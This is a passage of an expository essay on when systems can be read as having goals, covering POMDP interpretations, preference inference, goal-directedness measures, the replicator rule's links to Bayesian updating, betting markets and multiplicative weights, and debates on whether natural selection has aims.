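So far the observer has looked only at inputs and outputs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, suppose instead that the observer knows how the system works inside. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent collects rewards that depend on a hidden state of the world, about which it has only indirect evidence. To interpret a system as solving such a problem, the observer translates each of the system's internal states into a set of probabilities for the hidden state. Whenever an input changes the internal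 state, the probabilities must change as Bayes' theorem requires, and the system's output must always be the best action given those probabilities.

Biehl and Virgo give an example whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. The observer reads this as the probability that the hidden state, which can be 1 or 2, is 1. The machine outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188, and otherwise outputs 2. Suppose the number is 0.1. The machine outputs 1, and in the problem this action leaves a 47% chance that the next hidden state is 1. The machine then receives an input that has probability 0.2 if the hidden state is 1 and 0.6 if it is 2. Bayes' theorem gives

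(0.47 × 0.2) ÷ (0.47 × 0.2 + 0.53 × 0.6) ≈ 0.23

and this is also the number to which the machine's own mechanics take it. It next outputs 2.

This requirement is stricter than fitting the outward behaviour, because the inner workings must match too. But it only requires the beliefs to be consistent, not true. The problem can be entirely unlike the machine's real surroundings, and the rewards exist only in the interpretation. McGregor and colleagues note that the formal conditions for reading a machine's states as consistent beliefs are fairly weak, and that more than one such reading is usually possible. The requirement is too strict in one respect, though, because it excludes any system whose updating only approximates Bayes' theorem.

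### Goals and planning errors

Perhaps the observer should use the system's real environment instead of an invented one. Machine learning researchers call the problem of inferring a system's goal from its behaviour in a known environment inverse reinforcement learning. If the system always did what was best for its goal, its behaviour would rule out many goals, but real systems make mistakes. When a chess program gives away its bishops, an observer might say that its goal is to win but it undervalues bishops, or that its goal is to lose its bishops and it does this well.

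Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that observers can't settle such questions from behaviour, even with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. They split a system into a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into a rule for behaviour. The observer sees only the rule and has to infer the pair, but many pairs produce the same rule. The chess program might have a perfect planner and the goal of making exactly the moves it makes, or no goal and a planner that makes those moves regardless. Reversing the goal in any pair that fits, and replacing the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it receives, also produces the same moves.

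A preference for simplicity does not rule out these contrived pairs, because they are almost as simple as an explanation can be. Suppose the shortest description of the program's rule takes 1,000 bits. Any goal and planner that together produce the rule also describe it, so no pair can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. The pair "a perfect planner whose goal is to follow this rule" takes 1,000 bits plus a few more to describe the perfect planner. The explanation that people find natural, with a sensible goal and a realistic set of mistakes, has to specify both the rule and the correct way to divide it into a goal and a planner, so it is no simpler and may well be longer.

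Dennett's point about compression still holds, because all the pairs predict the same moves, and an observer who only wants to know the next move can use whichever pair is easiest to work with. The difference between the pairs matters when someone changes the system or wants to help it. With more time to calculate, a weak player who wants to win should play better, while a player who loses on purpose should find more reliable ways to lose. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the observer needs further assumptions about how goals relate to behaviour, and can't get these from the behaviour itself.

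### Does a goal predict better than a mechanism?

An observer could instead ask how much a goal helps, and compare it with some rival way of predicting. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg did this in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They set two families of predictors against each other, one that ascribes goals and one that treats the system as a mere device that turns inputs into outputs. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe it, the goal-based family gives more weight to simpler goals, and assumes that the system usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

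P(agent given behaviour) = wA ÷ (wA + (1 − w)D)

Here *w* is the probability of "agent" before any observation, and *A* and *D* are the probabilities that the goal-based and device-based predictors assigned to the behaviour that occurred. Suppose a mouse reaches a fork ten times and goes towards the cheese each time, although someone keeps moving the cheese from side to side. A predictor that assigns probability 0.95 to each turn towards the cheese gives this record a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. One that treats each turn as a coin toss gives it about 0.001. If *w* is ½, the probability that the mouse is an agent rises above 0.99 after these ten turns.

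But a coin toss is a weak alternative to test a goal against. The device "turn towards the stronger smell" predicts the mouse's behaviour as well as any goal does, and if the goal is compared with this device instead, the result depends mainly on which description was assumed to be simpler at the start. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* objects more generally that the comparison treats agents and devices as separate classes, even though every deterministic device is optimal for some task. The method can still measure which description accounts for the behaviour more simply, relative to a chosen set of goals and devices, but this does not establish that the mouse is an agent.

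### How much better than chance?

MacDermott and colleagues avoid having to list devices by comparing every goal with pure chance. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, uses a family of imaginary agents that pursue the same goal with different degrees of skill. For a single decision, an imaginary agent takes an action of utility *u* with a probability proportional to exp(βu). If β is zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. Apart from its degree of success, each agent is as random as possible, so that the model assumes nothing else about how it behaves. The measure takes the value of β that best predicts the real system:

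MEG = the highest average, over all β, of log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/n)

where *n* is the number of available actions and log is the natural logarithm. When there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best imaginary agent does the same, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible with two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because β can be negative. The measure therefore detects a systematic relation to the cheese but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's work would lead us to expect.

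A system scores zero for anything it can't affect, and multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score. The lectern also scores zero if staying put is its only option, because log 1 is zero. But if someone insists that it could have moved, and measures it against its own position, it gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic rule gets the maximum score when the target is the system's own actions, so they advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. A thermostat's score is informative when the target is the temperature of the room, but means very little when the target is the position of the switch.

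MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents that cross a small grid beside a cliff, with wind that sometimes blows them towards it. Agents that moved at random more often scored lower. The researchers then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. Agents that performed the task perfectly now scored lower for that goal, because many other rules would also have done well. But their scores stayed high when the program could choose the goal that fitted best. The agents headed for the nearest squares of the goal, so a goal consisting of those squares alone predicted their behaviour better than the one the researchers had set.

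The measure also has trouble telling ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. If a thermostat can affect a guest's comfort only by changing the temperature, it scores at least as high for the temperature as for the comfort. This helps in detecting goals early, because an agent with plans for next week must also show up as goal-directed about tomorrow, but it also makes the agent's ultimate goal harder to identify.

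Finally, the score covers only the situations that a system encounters. Two nearly identical rules can receive very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid. A goal can also predict behaviour well merely because it has so far coincided with another goal. For a duckling in the wild, for example, "follow the first moving thing" coincides with "stay near mother".

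### Would the system adapt?

One can separate such goals by changing what the system's actions do and seeing whether its behaviour changes to suit. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) uses this test to define an agent, roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. Suppose someone rewires a maze so that turning left now leads to the food on the right. A mouse passes the test only if it learns to turn left. The punishing environment can't help a system pass, because it contains only a copy of the system's present rule and gives no reason for the rule to change.

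MacDermott and colleagues point out two limitations of this definition. The observer has to decide by hand which parts of the causal model are events and which are the mechanisms that produce them, and the definition gives only a yes-or-no answer. They still suggest that this kind of intervention might separate true goals from those that only happen to fit the behaviour.

The answer also depends on how much of a system's history the observer includes, because the definition, as Biehl and Virgo note, takes into account how the system came about. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an installed thermostat will still switch it on in the cold and make the room colder, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But if its makers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so the thermostat and its makers together pass. Similarly, a cactus on an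 island without browsing animals may keep its spines for life, while its descendants lose theirs over many generations.

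## The update rule shared by natural selection, betting markets and learning algorithms

The cactus's descendants would lose their spines because plants without spines would leave more offspring on the island and so make up more of each new generation. Biologists calculate this kind of change with the replicator rule:

new share = old share × score ÷ average score

A type's share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it, and its score is its fitness. The average weights each type's score by its share. Statisticians use the same formula to revise probabilities, and computer scientists use it to write programs that learn which option works best. It also describes how money moves between certain gamblers.

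### Four readings of one formula

Suppose half the cacti on the island have no spines, 30% have a few and 20% have many. Each seedling has one parent and is of the same type. The three types leave on average 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 surviving offspring per plant, so the average fitness is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69

The spineless plants' new share is 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.65, and the other two shares become about 0.26 and 0.09. The population is shrinking, because its average fitness is below 1, but this doesn't affect the shares. If every plant left ten times as many offspring, the average would also be ten times as high and the new shares would be the same. Biologists often use a continuous version of the rule, in which each type's share grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to that type's fitness minus the average fitness.

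Suppose a friend has one of three bags of marbles, and you think the probabilities that it is the first, second or third are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Red marbles make up 90% of the first bag, 60% of the second and 30% of the third. Your friend draws a red one. To apply Bayes' theorem, you multiply each bag's probability by the probability of drawing red from that bag (its likelihood), then divide by the overall probability of red. This is the same calculation as before, so your new probabilities are about 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09. Harper (2009) matched the two formulas term by term in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009) independently made the same connection in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*.

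For the third reading, suppose three traders have £500, £300 and £200, and believe the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. They can buy rain tickets, which pay £1 if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay £1 if it doesn't. Each trader divides all her money between the two in proportion to her beliefs, so the first spends £450 on rain tickets and £50 on dry ones. Together they spend £690 on rain tickets and £310 on dry ones. The market sells 1,000 tickets of each kind, so that it pays out exactly the £1,000 it took in, and a rain ticket therefore costs 69p. If it rains, the first trader gets £450 ÷ 0.69, or about £652, and the others get about £261 and £87.

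This strategy is called Kelly betting, and it maximises the long-run growth rate of a trader's wealth. A trader who maximised her expected profit would stake everything whenever the odds favoured her, and would almost certainly go bankrupt eventually. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that when every trader bets this way, the market price equals the average of their probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Each result then moves money between traders just as Bayes' theorem moves probability between hypotheses.

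Finally, a program might choose one of ten routes for a delivery van each day and then learn how well each route would have done. The multiplicative-weights algorithm gives each route a share, which is the probability of choosing it. After each trip, it multiplies every share by 1 + ε × payoff, where ε is a small positive number called the learning rate, and divides by the average as before. *Making the most of potential* points out that as ε grows without limit, the 1 becomes negligible and the score is in effect the payoff itself.

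| Reading | Share | Score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | fraction of the population | fitness | average fitness |
| Bayes' theorem | probability of a hypothesis | probability of the evidence under that hypothesis | overall probability of the evidence |
| Betting market | fraction of the money | probability the trader gave to what happened | price of the winning ticket |
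| Multiplicative weights | probability of choosing an option | 1 + ε × payoff | 1 + ε × average payoff |

Most AI training doesn't use the replicator rule, which multiplies the shares of competing options. The usual method adds small corrections to a single list of parameters.

### A market that learns although no trader does

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market with 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and never changed their beliefs. They bet 150 times on an event whose true probability was one half, and the price closely followed the fraction of times the event had occurred so far. After 15 rounds, in which the event had occurred ten times, the richest bettors were those who believed its probability was about two-thirds. The price changed only because money moved to the bettors who had predicted better.

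The result depends on how the traders bet. The proof assumes that they ignore their own effect on the price and don't learn from the price. In another simulation, each trader bet only a fifth of the Kelly amount, and the price kept fluctuating because recent results affected it more than old ones. Someone who watched only the price might attribute this pattern to forgetting rather than to cautious betting.

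### What the rule guarantees

After any number of rounds, a trader's share of the money is her starting share, multiplied by her score and divided by the average score in each round. Her share can't exceed 1, so

starting share × product of her scores ≤ product of the average scores

To turn this into a statement about accuracy, Beygelzimer and colleagues use log loss, which is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right loses nothing, while one who gave rain a probability of 0.69 loses about 0.37 if it rains. The market's forecast is its price. Taking logarithms of both sides and adding up the losses over all the rounds gives

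market's total loss ≤ trader's total loss + log(1 ÷ trader's starting share)

If a hundred traders start with equal wealth, the last term is log 100, or about 4.6. After a thousand days of betting on rain, the market's total loss is therefore at most 4.6 more than the best trader's, a difference of less than 0.005 per day. Nobody has to know in advance which trader will be best, and the bound holds even if someone chooses the outcomes to make the market do badly.

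The proof uses only the update rule and the fact that no share exceeds 1, so it doesn't require a mind or a goal. For the cacti, the result means only that the whole population is at least as large as any part of it. If half the plants start out spineless, the population will always be at least half as large as it would have been if all of them had started out spineless.

### Regret

A delivery program's payoffs are not probabilities, so log loss is the wrong measure of its performance. Computer scientists instead use regret, which is the total payoff of the best single option in hindsight minus the learner's own expected total. We can derive a bound on regret from the same inequality. Suppose the program starts with equal shares for *n* routes, makes *T* trips, and gets payoffs between −1 and 1. Then for every route

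sum of log(1 + ε × learner's payoff) ≥ sum of log(1 + ε × route's payoff) − log n

The logarithm of 1 + z is never more than z, and if z is at least −½, it is never less than z − z². Using the first fact on the left and the second on the right, and then dividing by ε, gives

regret ≤ εT + (log n) ÷ ε

A high learning rate makes the first term large, because the program overreacts to each day's traffic. A low one makes the second term large, because the program takes too long to abandon bad routes. The two terms are equal, and their sum is smallest, when ε is √(log n ÷ T), which gives

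regret ≤ 2√(T log n)

as long as this value of ε is no more than ½. With ten routes and 10,000 trips, ε is about 0.015 and the regret is at most about 303, or 0.03 per trip. If the program makes four times as many trips, its maximum total regret doubles and its maximum regret per trip halves.

A program with low regret can still perform poorly, because the regret bound compares it only with drivers who take the same route every day. If one route is clear on even days and another on odd days, a driver who alternates between them could do much better. Low-regret learners who play a game against each other also need not reach a Nash equilibrium, as *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) notes.

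### Do genes play a game?

The cactus example assumed that each plant has one parent. Sexual reproduction breaks up successful combinations of genes and costs time and energy, so biologists have long wondered why it is so common. In *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014) proposed that the equations for a sexual population under weak selection also describe a game between genes that use multiplicative weights.

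Each gene in this game is a player, and its options are its alleles (the different forms the gene can take). The probability of choosing an allele is that allele's share of the population. All the genes get the same payoff, which depends on the fitness of the whole combination. Selection is weak if every combination has a fitness between 1 − s and 1 + s for some small number s, which is also the learning rate.

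An allele's score is its average fitness across the partners it can occur with. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, give an example with two genes. One allele has a fitness of 1.5 with the first allele of the other gene and 1.2 with the second. If 40% of the population carry the first partner and 60% carry the second, the allele's score is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.32. The population's average fitness is 1.005, so the allele's share rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. The fitness differences here are too large to count as weak selection, but the calculation is the same.

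Chastain and colleagues argue in an earlier version of the work, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), that sex favours alleles that work well with many different partners. Papadimitriou, one of the four authors, also suspected that part of the purpose of sex is to carry out the algorithm, though according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of Life* (2014) he hadn't proved it. But Meir and Parkes point out that asexual populations also follow multiplicative weights, as a single player choosing between whole combinations of genes. Carrying out the algorithm therefore can't by itself explain why organisms have sex.

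The 2012 version assumes an infinite population that mates at random, with one copy of each gene per organism, generations that don't overlap and no mutation. It also assumes that organisms inherit each gene independently of the others, and that alleles remain randomly combined across the population. Meir and Parkes object that selection makes the last assumption false. After one generation in their example, 9.4% of the population carry a particular pair of alleles, compared with the 8.8% expected if alleles were combined at random. These errors can build up until the population reaches a state the game did not predict.

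Meir and Parkes correct the result by scoring each allele on the partners it actually occurs with. If selection acts before the genes recombine, their version is exact for any strength of selection, but it gives only each allele's share, not how often particular alleles occur together. The regret bound still applies, but the strength of selection fixes a gene's learning rate, whereas a programmer can choose a lower rate for a longer run. The population's average fitness may therefore stay below that of the best single allele in hindsight by up to s², however long selection continues.

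Chastain and colleagues also describe each gene as maximising its total fitness over the generations, plus a measure of diversity. Meir and Parkes reply that this claim amounts to low regret, which any population will have after settling at a Nash equilibrium, however low its fitness. For example, two hunters who always hunt hares have no regret, because neither could have caught a stag alone. In simulations with a thousand random sets of fitness values, most populations settled below the highest fitness available. *Game changing mutation* adds that Chastain and colleagues don't show that fitness constantly rises, or that the process settles at all. Biologists had already proved that it settles under weak selection, but Meir and Parkes cite known counterexamples to the claim that it always does.

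Even if multiplicative weights matched selection exactly, it wouldn't be the only correct description of it. IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) summarises a commentary by the biologist Nick Barton and two colleagues that lists several equivalent descriptions. The summary compares them to the different formulations of classical mechanics. A physicist can calculate a ball's path from the forces on it or from a principle that the path minimises a certain quantity, and the second method doesn't show that the ball is trying to minimise anything.

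### Where do new types come from?

The rule can't introduce a type that isn't already present, because multiplying a share of zero by any score gives zero. Similarly, under Bayes' theorem, if you start by giving a fourth bag of marbles a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Real populations get new types from mutation, a second step in which each type loses some of its share to others.

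Akyıldız's *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) gives mutation a Bayesian reading as well. Someone tracking a submarine by sonar uses Bayes' theorem after each signal, then spreads some probability to nearby positions because the submarine may have moved. Mutation spreads shares of the population between types in the same way, but cacti mutate whether or not the best design for a cactus has changed. The mathematics also requires a list of all possible types from the start, just as the tracker needs a map of all possible positions.

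Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, argues that mutation breaks the analogy with Bayesian learning, and compares evolution to a series of experiments instead. A mutant seedling is like a treated patient, and its unmutated parent is the control. Chance assigns the treatments, since a point mutation (a change to a single letter of DNA) is roughly as likely to happen whether it helps or harms. If each type's fitness stays constant, the change in average fitness from one generation to the next is

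variance of fitness ÷ average fitness + effect of mutation

For the three types of cactus, the variance in fitness is about 0.055, so selection alone raises average fitness from 0.69 to about 0.77. Harmful mutations reduce this gain. But average fitness can fall even without mutation if each type's fitness depends on how common the other types are.

Iacovacci's comparison explains better than the Bayesian one how the population gets something new to test. However, an experimenter compares treated patients with controls to estimate the effect of the treatment, and nothing in a population of cacti makes such an estimate. Helpful mutations spread because the plants that carry them leave more offspring. In a small population, a helpful mutation may also disappear by chance, which Iacovacci's formula leaves out.

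### Can fitness be read as a prediction?

If fitness just means leaving more offspring, saying that the fitter cacti left more offspring explains nothing. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, try to solve this problem by treating each type as a prediction about its environment. A type's fitness in a given environment is then the probability it assigns to that environment, multiplied by a factor that is the same for all types. They claim exactness only for selection among asexual organisms with one copy of each gene and separate generations.

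Suppose animals browse on the island in some years but not in others. Spined cacti leave 1.2 offspring each in a browsing year and 0.8 in other years, while spineless ones leave 0.4 and 1.6. If we divide these numbers by 2, we can treat the results as each type's predicted probabilities of browsing and no browsing, which are 0.6 and 0.4 for the spined plants and 0.2 and 0.8 for the spineless ones. Bettencourt and colleagues show that the type with the most accurate prediction wins in the long run. If browsing happens every other year, the number of spined plants is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 every two years, and the number of spineless plants by only 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64, so the spined plants take over.

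But suppose a disease-resistant type leaves more offspring than the spined plants in both kinds of year. Its probabilities for browsing and for no browsing would both have to be higher than theirs, which is impossible because each type's two probabilities must add up to 1. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, prove the corresponding result for games, in which the opponent's moves take the place of the kinds of year. With two options, the Bayesian reading exists only if each option does better than the other against some move, or if both have the same payoff against every move. When a player has more options than the opponent has moves, the reading almost never exists.

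The reading could be made to fit the cacti by adding a third kind of year that never comes and saying that the spined plants assign more of their probability to it. But the same addition would fit any fitness values, so it would be as uninformative as inventing an environment to make a lectern rational.

A likelihood also isn't a goal. The first bag gives red marbles a probability of 0.9, but it has no preference for red. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how far Bayesian updating can differ from rational choice. They also study a different way of scoring options, using the logarithms of the probabilities of the opponent's moves, which allows a Bayesian reading of every game. Under this scoring, an option that has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does dies out, although a rational player who wanted those payoffs would always choose it.

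### Scores that depend on the shares

Bayes' theorem requires likelihoods that don't change with the probabilities of the hypotheses. For example, the probability of drawing a red marble from the first bag doesn't depend on how confident you are that your friend has that bag. The replicator rule has no such requirement, so Harper describes Bayesian inference as a special case of it. Shalizi also shows that Bayesian updating follows the replicator rule.

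The Hawk–Dove game doesn't meet the requirement, because Hawks are fitter than Doves only while they make up less than half the population. In Bayesian terms, this is like a detective whose evidence suggests the butler is guilty when she thinks he is probably innocent, and innocent when she thinks he is probably guilty. Her probability that he is guilty would settle at one half, however much evidence came in.

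The inequality behind the regret bound still holds for this population, because its proof doesn't assume that the scores are fixed. But it compares the population's fitness only with the fitness Hawks had in the mixture that actually occurred. When half the animals are Hawks, a Hawk gains half a unit of fitness per contest on average, whereas in a population of only Hawks it would lose one unit.

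## Whether natural selection and machine training have aims of their own

Someone could explain the Hawk–Dove population by saying that each animal tries to get as much as it can from its contests, or that natural selection tries to make half the animals Hawks. Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* defends treating organisms as agents, but not treating selection itself as one.

According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha relies on three facts about organisms: many behave in goal-directed ways, many adjust their behaviour to their circumstances, and they have traits that evolved because those traits helped earlier organisms reproduce. A cactus has such traits even though it has no mind. Natural selection has none, because it didn't evolve by natural selection. To treat it as an agent, we would need to find something that it reliably increases.

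Some writers make the stronger claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity which neither their physiology nor natural selection can explain. *Biological agency* argues that this claim is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it. Okasha's position doesn't depend on this claim, because he thinks natural selection explains why organisms resemble agents.

### Organisms with conflicting parts

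Okasha adds a condition that he calls "unity of purpose". An organism is agent-like only if its different traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. Some flowering plants fail this condition because they have cytoplasmic male sterility, in which genes in their mitochondria stop them from making pollen. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, carry a few genes of their own, which most plants pass on through their seeds but not through their pollen.

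Suppose a plant normally sets 100 seeds and fathers another 100 through its pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops pollen production might save enough material for the plant to set 110 seeds. All 110 carry the gene, compared with 100 before, so the gene spreads. But a gene in the cell's nucleus has an even chance of getting into each seed the plant sets or fathers, so male sterility cuts its expected number of copies from 100 to 55.

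It makes little sense to say that the plant "wants" to be sterile, because sterility reduces its offspring from 200 to 110. Okasha instead attributes this goal to the mitochondrial genes.

Wilson objects that hardly any organism has complete unity of purpose. Many carry genes that spread at the expense of their other genes, for example by getting into more than half of the sperm. If Okasha's condition allows for some conflict, as Wilson thinks it must, then biologists can still treat the plant as the agent, just as we still treat people with conflicting motives as agents. They could say that the plant "tolerates" its mitochondria.

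Wilson raises a similar doubt about fire ants. Workers with one version of a gene kill queens that lack it, and probably recognise them by smell. A biologist could ascribe the goal of eliminating the rival version to the gene, but she could also ascribe it to the ants, since they do the killing.

Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees, but what we treat as the agent can still affect what we predict. If the mitochondrial genes gain from sterility and the nuclear genes lose, we should expect nuclear genes that restore pollen production to spread. Biologists have found such genes in many plants. The claim that the plant tolerates its mitochondria fits both the sterile plants and the restored ones, so it doesn't help us predict either.

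### Dennett's case for "Mother Nature"

Dennett applies the intentional stance to evolutionary processes as well as to organisms. He defends this in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of a book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He thinks that "who benefits?" is the central question in all evolutionary thinking, and that no sharp line separates real agents from things that merely behave like agents. In his view, biologists gain real insight by thinking about strategy when they study the "arms race" between stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome and the genes that suppress them.

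Godfrey-Smith warned against "Darwinian paranoia", the biologist Richard Francis's term for the tendency to explain every evolutionary outcome by reasons, plots and strategies. Dennett calls the term a "brilliant propaganda stroke" and complains that Godfrey-Smith's book contains no examples of biologists misled by this way of thinking. He also points out that Godfrey-Smith himself writes of cells that "prevent" others from reproducing.

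Godfrey-Smith replied with an example in which looking for a hidden beneficiary would mislead a biologist. In the example, microbes help their neighbours by releasing a useful chemical, at some disadvantage to themselves. Some make it with gene A and others with gene B, and having both genes is fatal. If microbes with A always live beside microbes with B, while those with neither gene live among themselves, both genes can spread, even though the help that A's carriers give never reaches another carrier of A. A biologist who thought that helping survives only when a gene helps its own copies would wrongly predict that this helping would die out.

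Dennett could answer that both genes benefit, because carriers of each receive help from carriers of the other. That is true, but we learned it by working out who lives beside whom, and ascribing a goal to either gene adds nothing to the explanation.

Natural selection has produced creatures with aims, such as people, but this doesn't help Dennett's case either. It would show that selection itself has aims only if nothing but a mind could produce a mind, an assumption people usually make when arguing for a divine designer.

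Veit tries to supply the harmful examples that Dennett asked for. In one experiment, some bacteria made a glue that held them together in a mat on the surface of a liquid, where they could get oxygen. Mutants that made no glue got the oxygen without using resources to make glue, and they multiplied until the mat fell apart. But the mutants could also leave the mat and start new ones, and groups with a life cycle that included them became fitter than groups with one that eliminated them. Yet biologists call such mutants "cheats", which makes them sound like a problem that a successful group has to solve.

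The example shows that a word like "cheat" can make a good hypothesis seem unlikely. However, the experimenters thought of the hypothesis anyway, and Veit doesn't show that the word stopped others from doing so. The example also concerns cells treated as agents, so it isn't a specific objection to talk of "Mother Nature". Okasha complains that such talk encourages people to think that selection leads to ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. We can check this with the Hawk–Dove game.

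### Does selection raise average fitness?

As before, the resource is worth 2 and an injury costs 4. If p is the share of Hawks in the population, the average results of a contest are

Hawk: −1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p

Dove: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

whole population: p(2 − 3p) + (1 − p)(1 − p) = 1 − 2p²

A population of Doves has an average fitness of 1. If a few Hawks appear by mutation, they get almost 2 each while the Doves get about 1, so the Hawks spread until they make up half the population. Average fitness falls at every step, ending at 1 − 2 × ¼ = 0.5. A process that aimed to maximise average fitness would have kept the Hawks out.

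The population moves towards half Hawks whether it starts with more Hawks or fewer. If we said instead that selection wanted this mixture, we would only be inferring the goal from the result, as with the lectern that supposedly wanted to stay where it was.

In other populations, even this isn't possible. Suppose three types beat one another as in rock–paper–scissors. When rock is common, paper spreads, then scissors, then rock again. In the standard model, the population can repeat this cycle forever. Because the population returns to its starting make-up, no quantity that depends only on that make-up can rise throughout the cycle.

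Sexual inheritance causes a different problem. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene tend to do better than people with two copies or none. But when two people with one copy have children, only about half of those children also have one copy. So the fittest type can't take over the population, however strongly selection favours it.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

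Biologists can still predict where the Hawk–Dove population will settle by asking which strategy is safe from invasion. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative can spread. To state this exactly, let E(S, T) be the average result for an animal with strategy S when it meets one with strategy T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy T,

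- E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or
- E(S, S) equals E(T, S), and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T).

While T is rare, nearly every opponent uses S, so each strategy's success depends mostly on how well it does against S. If S and T do equally well against S, the rare contests against T determine which does better overall.

Dove is not stable, because a Hawk gets 2 against a Dove while another Dove gets only 1. Hawk isn't stable either, because a Dove gets 0 against a Hawk while another Hawk gets −1. Now suppose every animal plays Hawk half the time, at random. Any mutant averages ½ against such an animal, whatever it does, so the second condition has to decide. If a mutant plays Hawk with probability q, the common strategy does better against the mutant than the mutant does against its own kind by

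E(S, T) − E(T, T) = 2(½ − q)²

This is positive unless q is also ½, so no other strategy can invade. For example, a pure Hawk loses an average of 1 against another Hawk, while the common strategy loses only ½.

When everyone follows an evolutionarily stable strategy, the population is at a Nash equilibrium, so each animal does as well as it can given what the others do. In the Hawk-Dove game, however, they would all do better as Doves. The animals that selection produces can therefore look rational even though selection lowers their average fitness.

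Gardner (2019) points out in *The agent concept is a scientific tool* that biologists use evolutionarily stable strategies to make comparisons, and know that no real population is exactly at equilibrium. For example, if an injury lowers an animal's payoff by 8 instead of 4, the stable share of Hawks falls from ½ to ¼. A biologist could therefore predict that animals with more dangerous weapons will fight less often, even if neither fraction is exactly right.

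Gardner judges the idea of an agent by whether it helps biologists make testable predictions. He compares it to the fractional rabbits in models of rabbit populations, which are useful even though no such rabbits exist. To ask which trait is best, a biologist has to say whose goal the trait is supposed to serve. Sometimes the answer doesn't change the predictions. For example, Gardner thinks a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium may count either as an agent or as part of the body's response to infection, because the cell and the body have the same interests.

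This is a good reason to treat organisms as agents, and sometimes genes or groups as well. But none of Gardner's examples requires treating natural selection itself as an agent. For example, a biologist can work out the effect of more dangerous weapons from the animals' interests alone.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The Hawk–Dove result seems to contradict Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that the rate at which natural selection increases fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance can't be negative, many biologists took the theorem to mean that selection never lowers a population's average fitness.

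George Price in 1972 and Warren Ewens in 1989 showed that Fisher meant his theorem to cover only the change in average fitness that comes from shifts in how common each gene is, with each gene's average effect on fitness held fixed. Fisher counted any change in those effects as a change in the gene's environment, which for him included the other genes in the population.

Suppose the share of Hawks rises from 10% to 20%. At 10%, a Hawk averages 1.7 and a Dove 0.9, so the population averages

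0.1 × 1.7 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.98

If these two values stayed the same while the shares changed, the average would become

0.2 × 1.7 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.06

This is the part that Fisher attributed to selection, a gain of 0.08. But when 20% of the animals are Hawks, a Hawk actually averages only 1.4 and a Dove 0.8, so the true average is

0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.92

Fisher's environment has therefore "deteriorated" by 0.14, and average fitness has fallen by 0.06 in total. The loss comes entirely from the Hawks that selection has added, since the weather and the food supply haven't changed.

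In this example the types breed true, so the variance in the theorem is the variance in fitness between them. In sexual populations it is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation explained by adding up the average effects of separate genes. This is the part selection can act on from one generation to the next, because parents pass on single genes more reliably than combinations.

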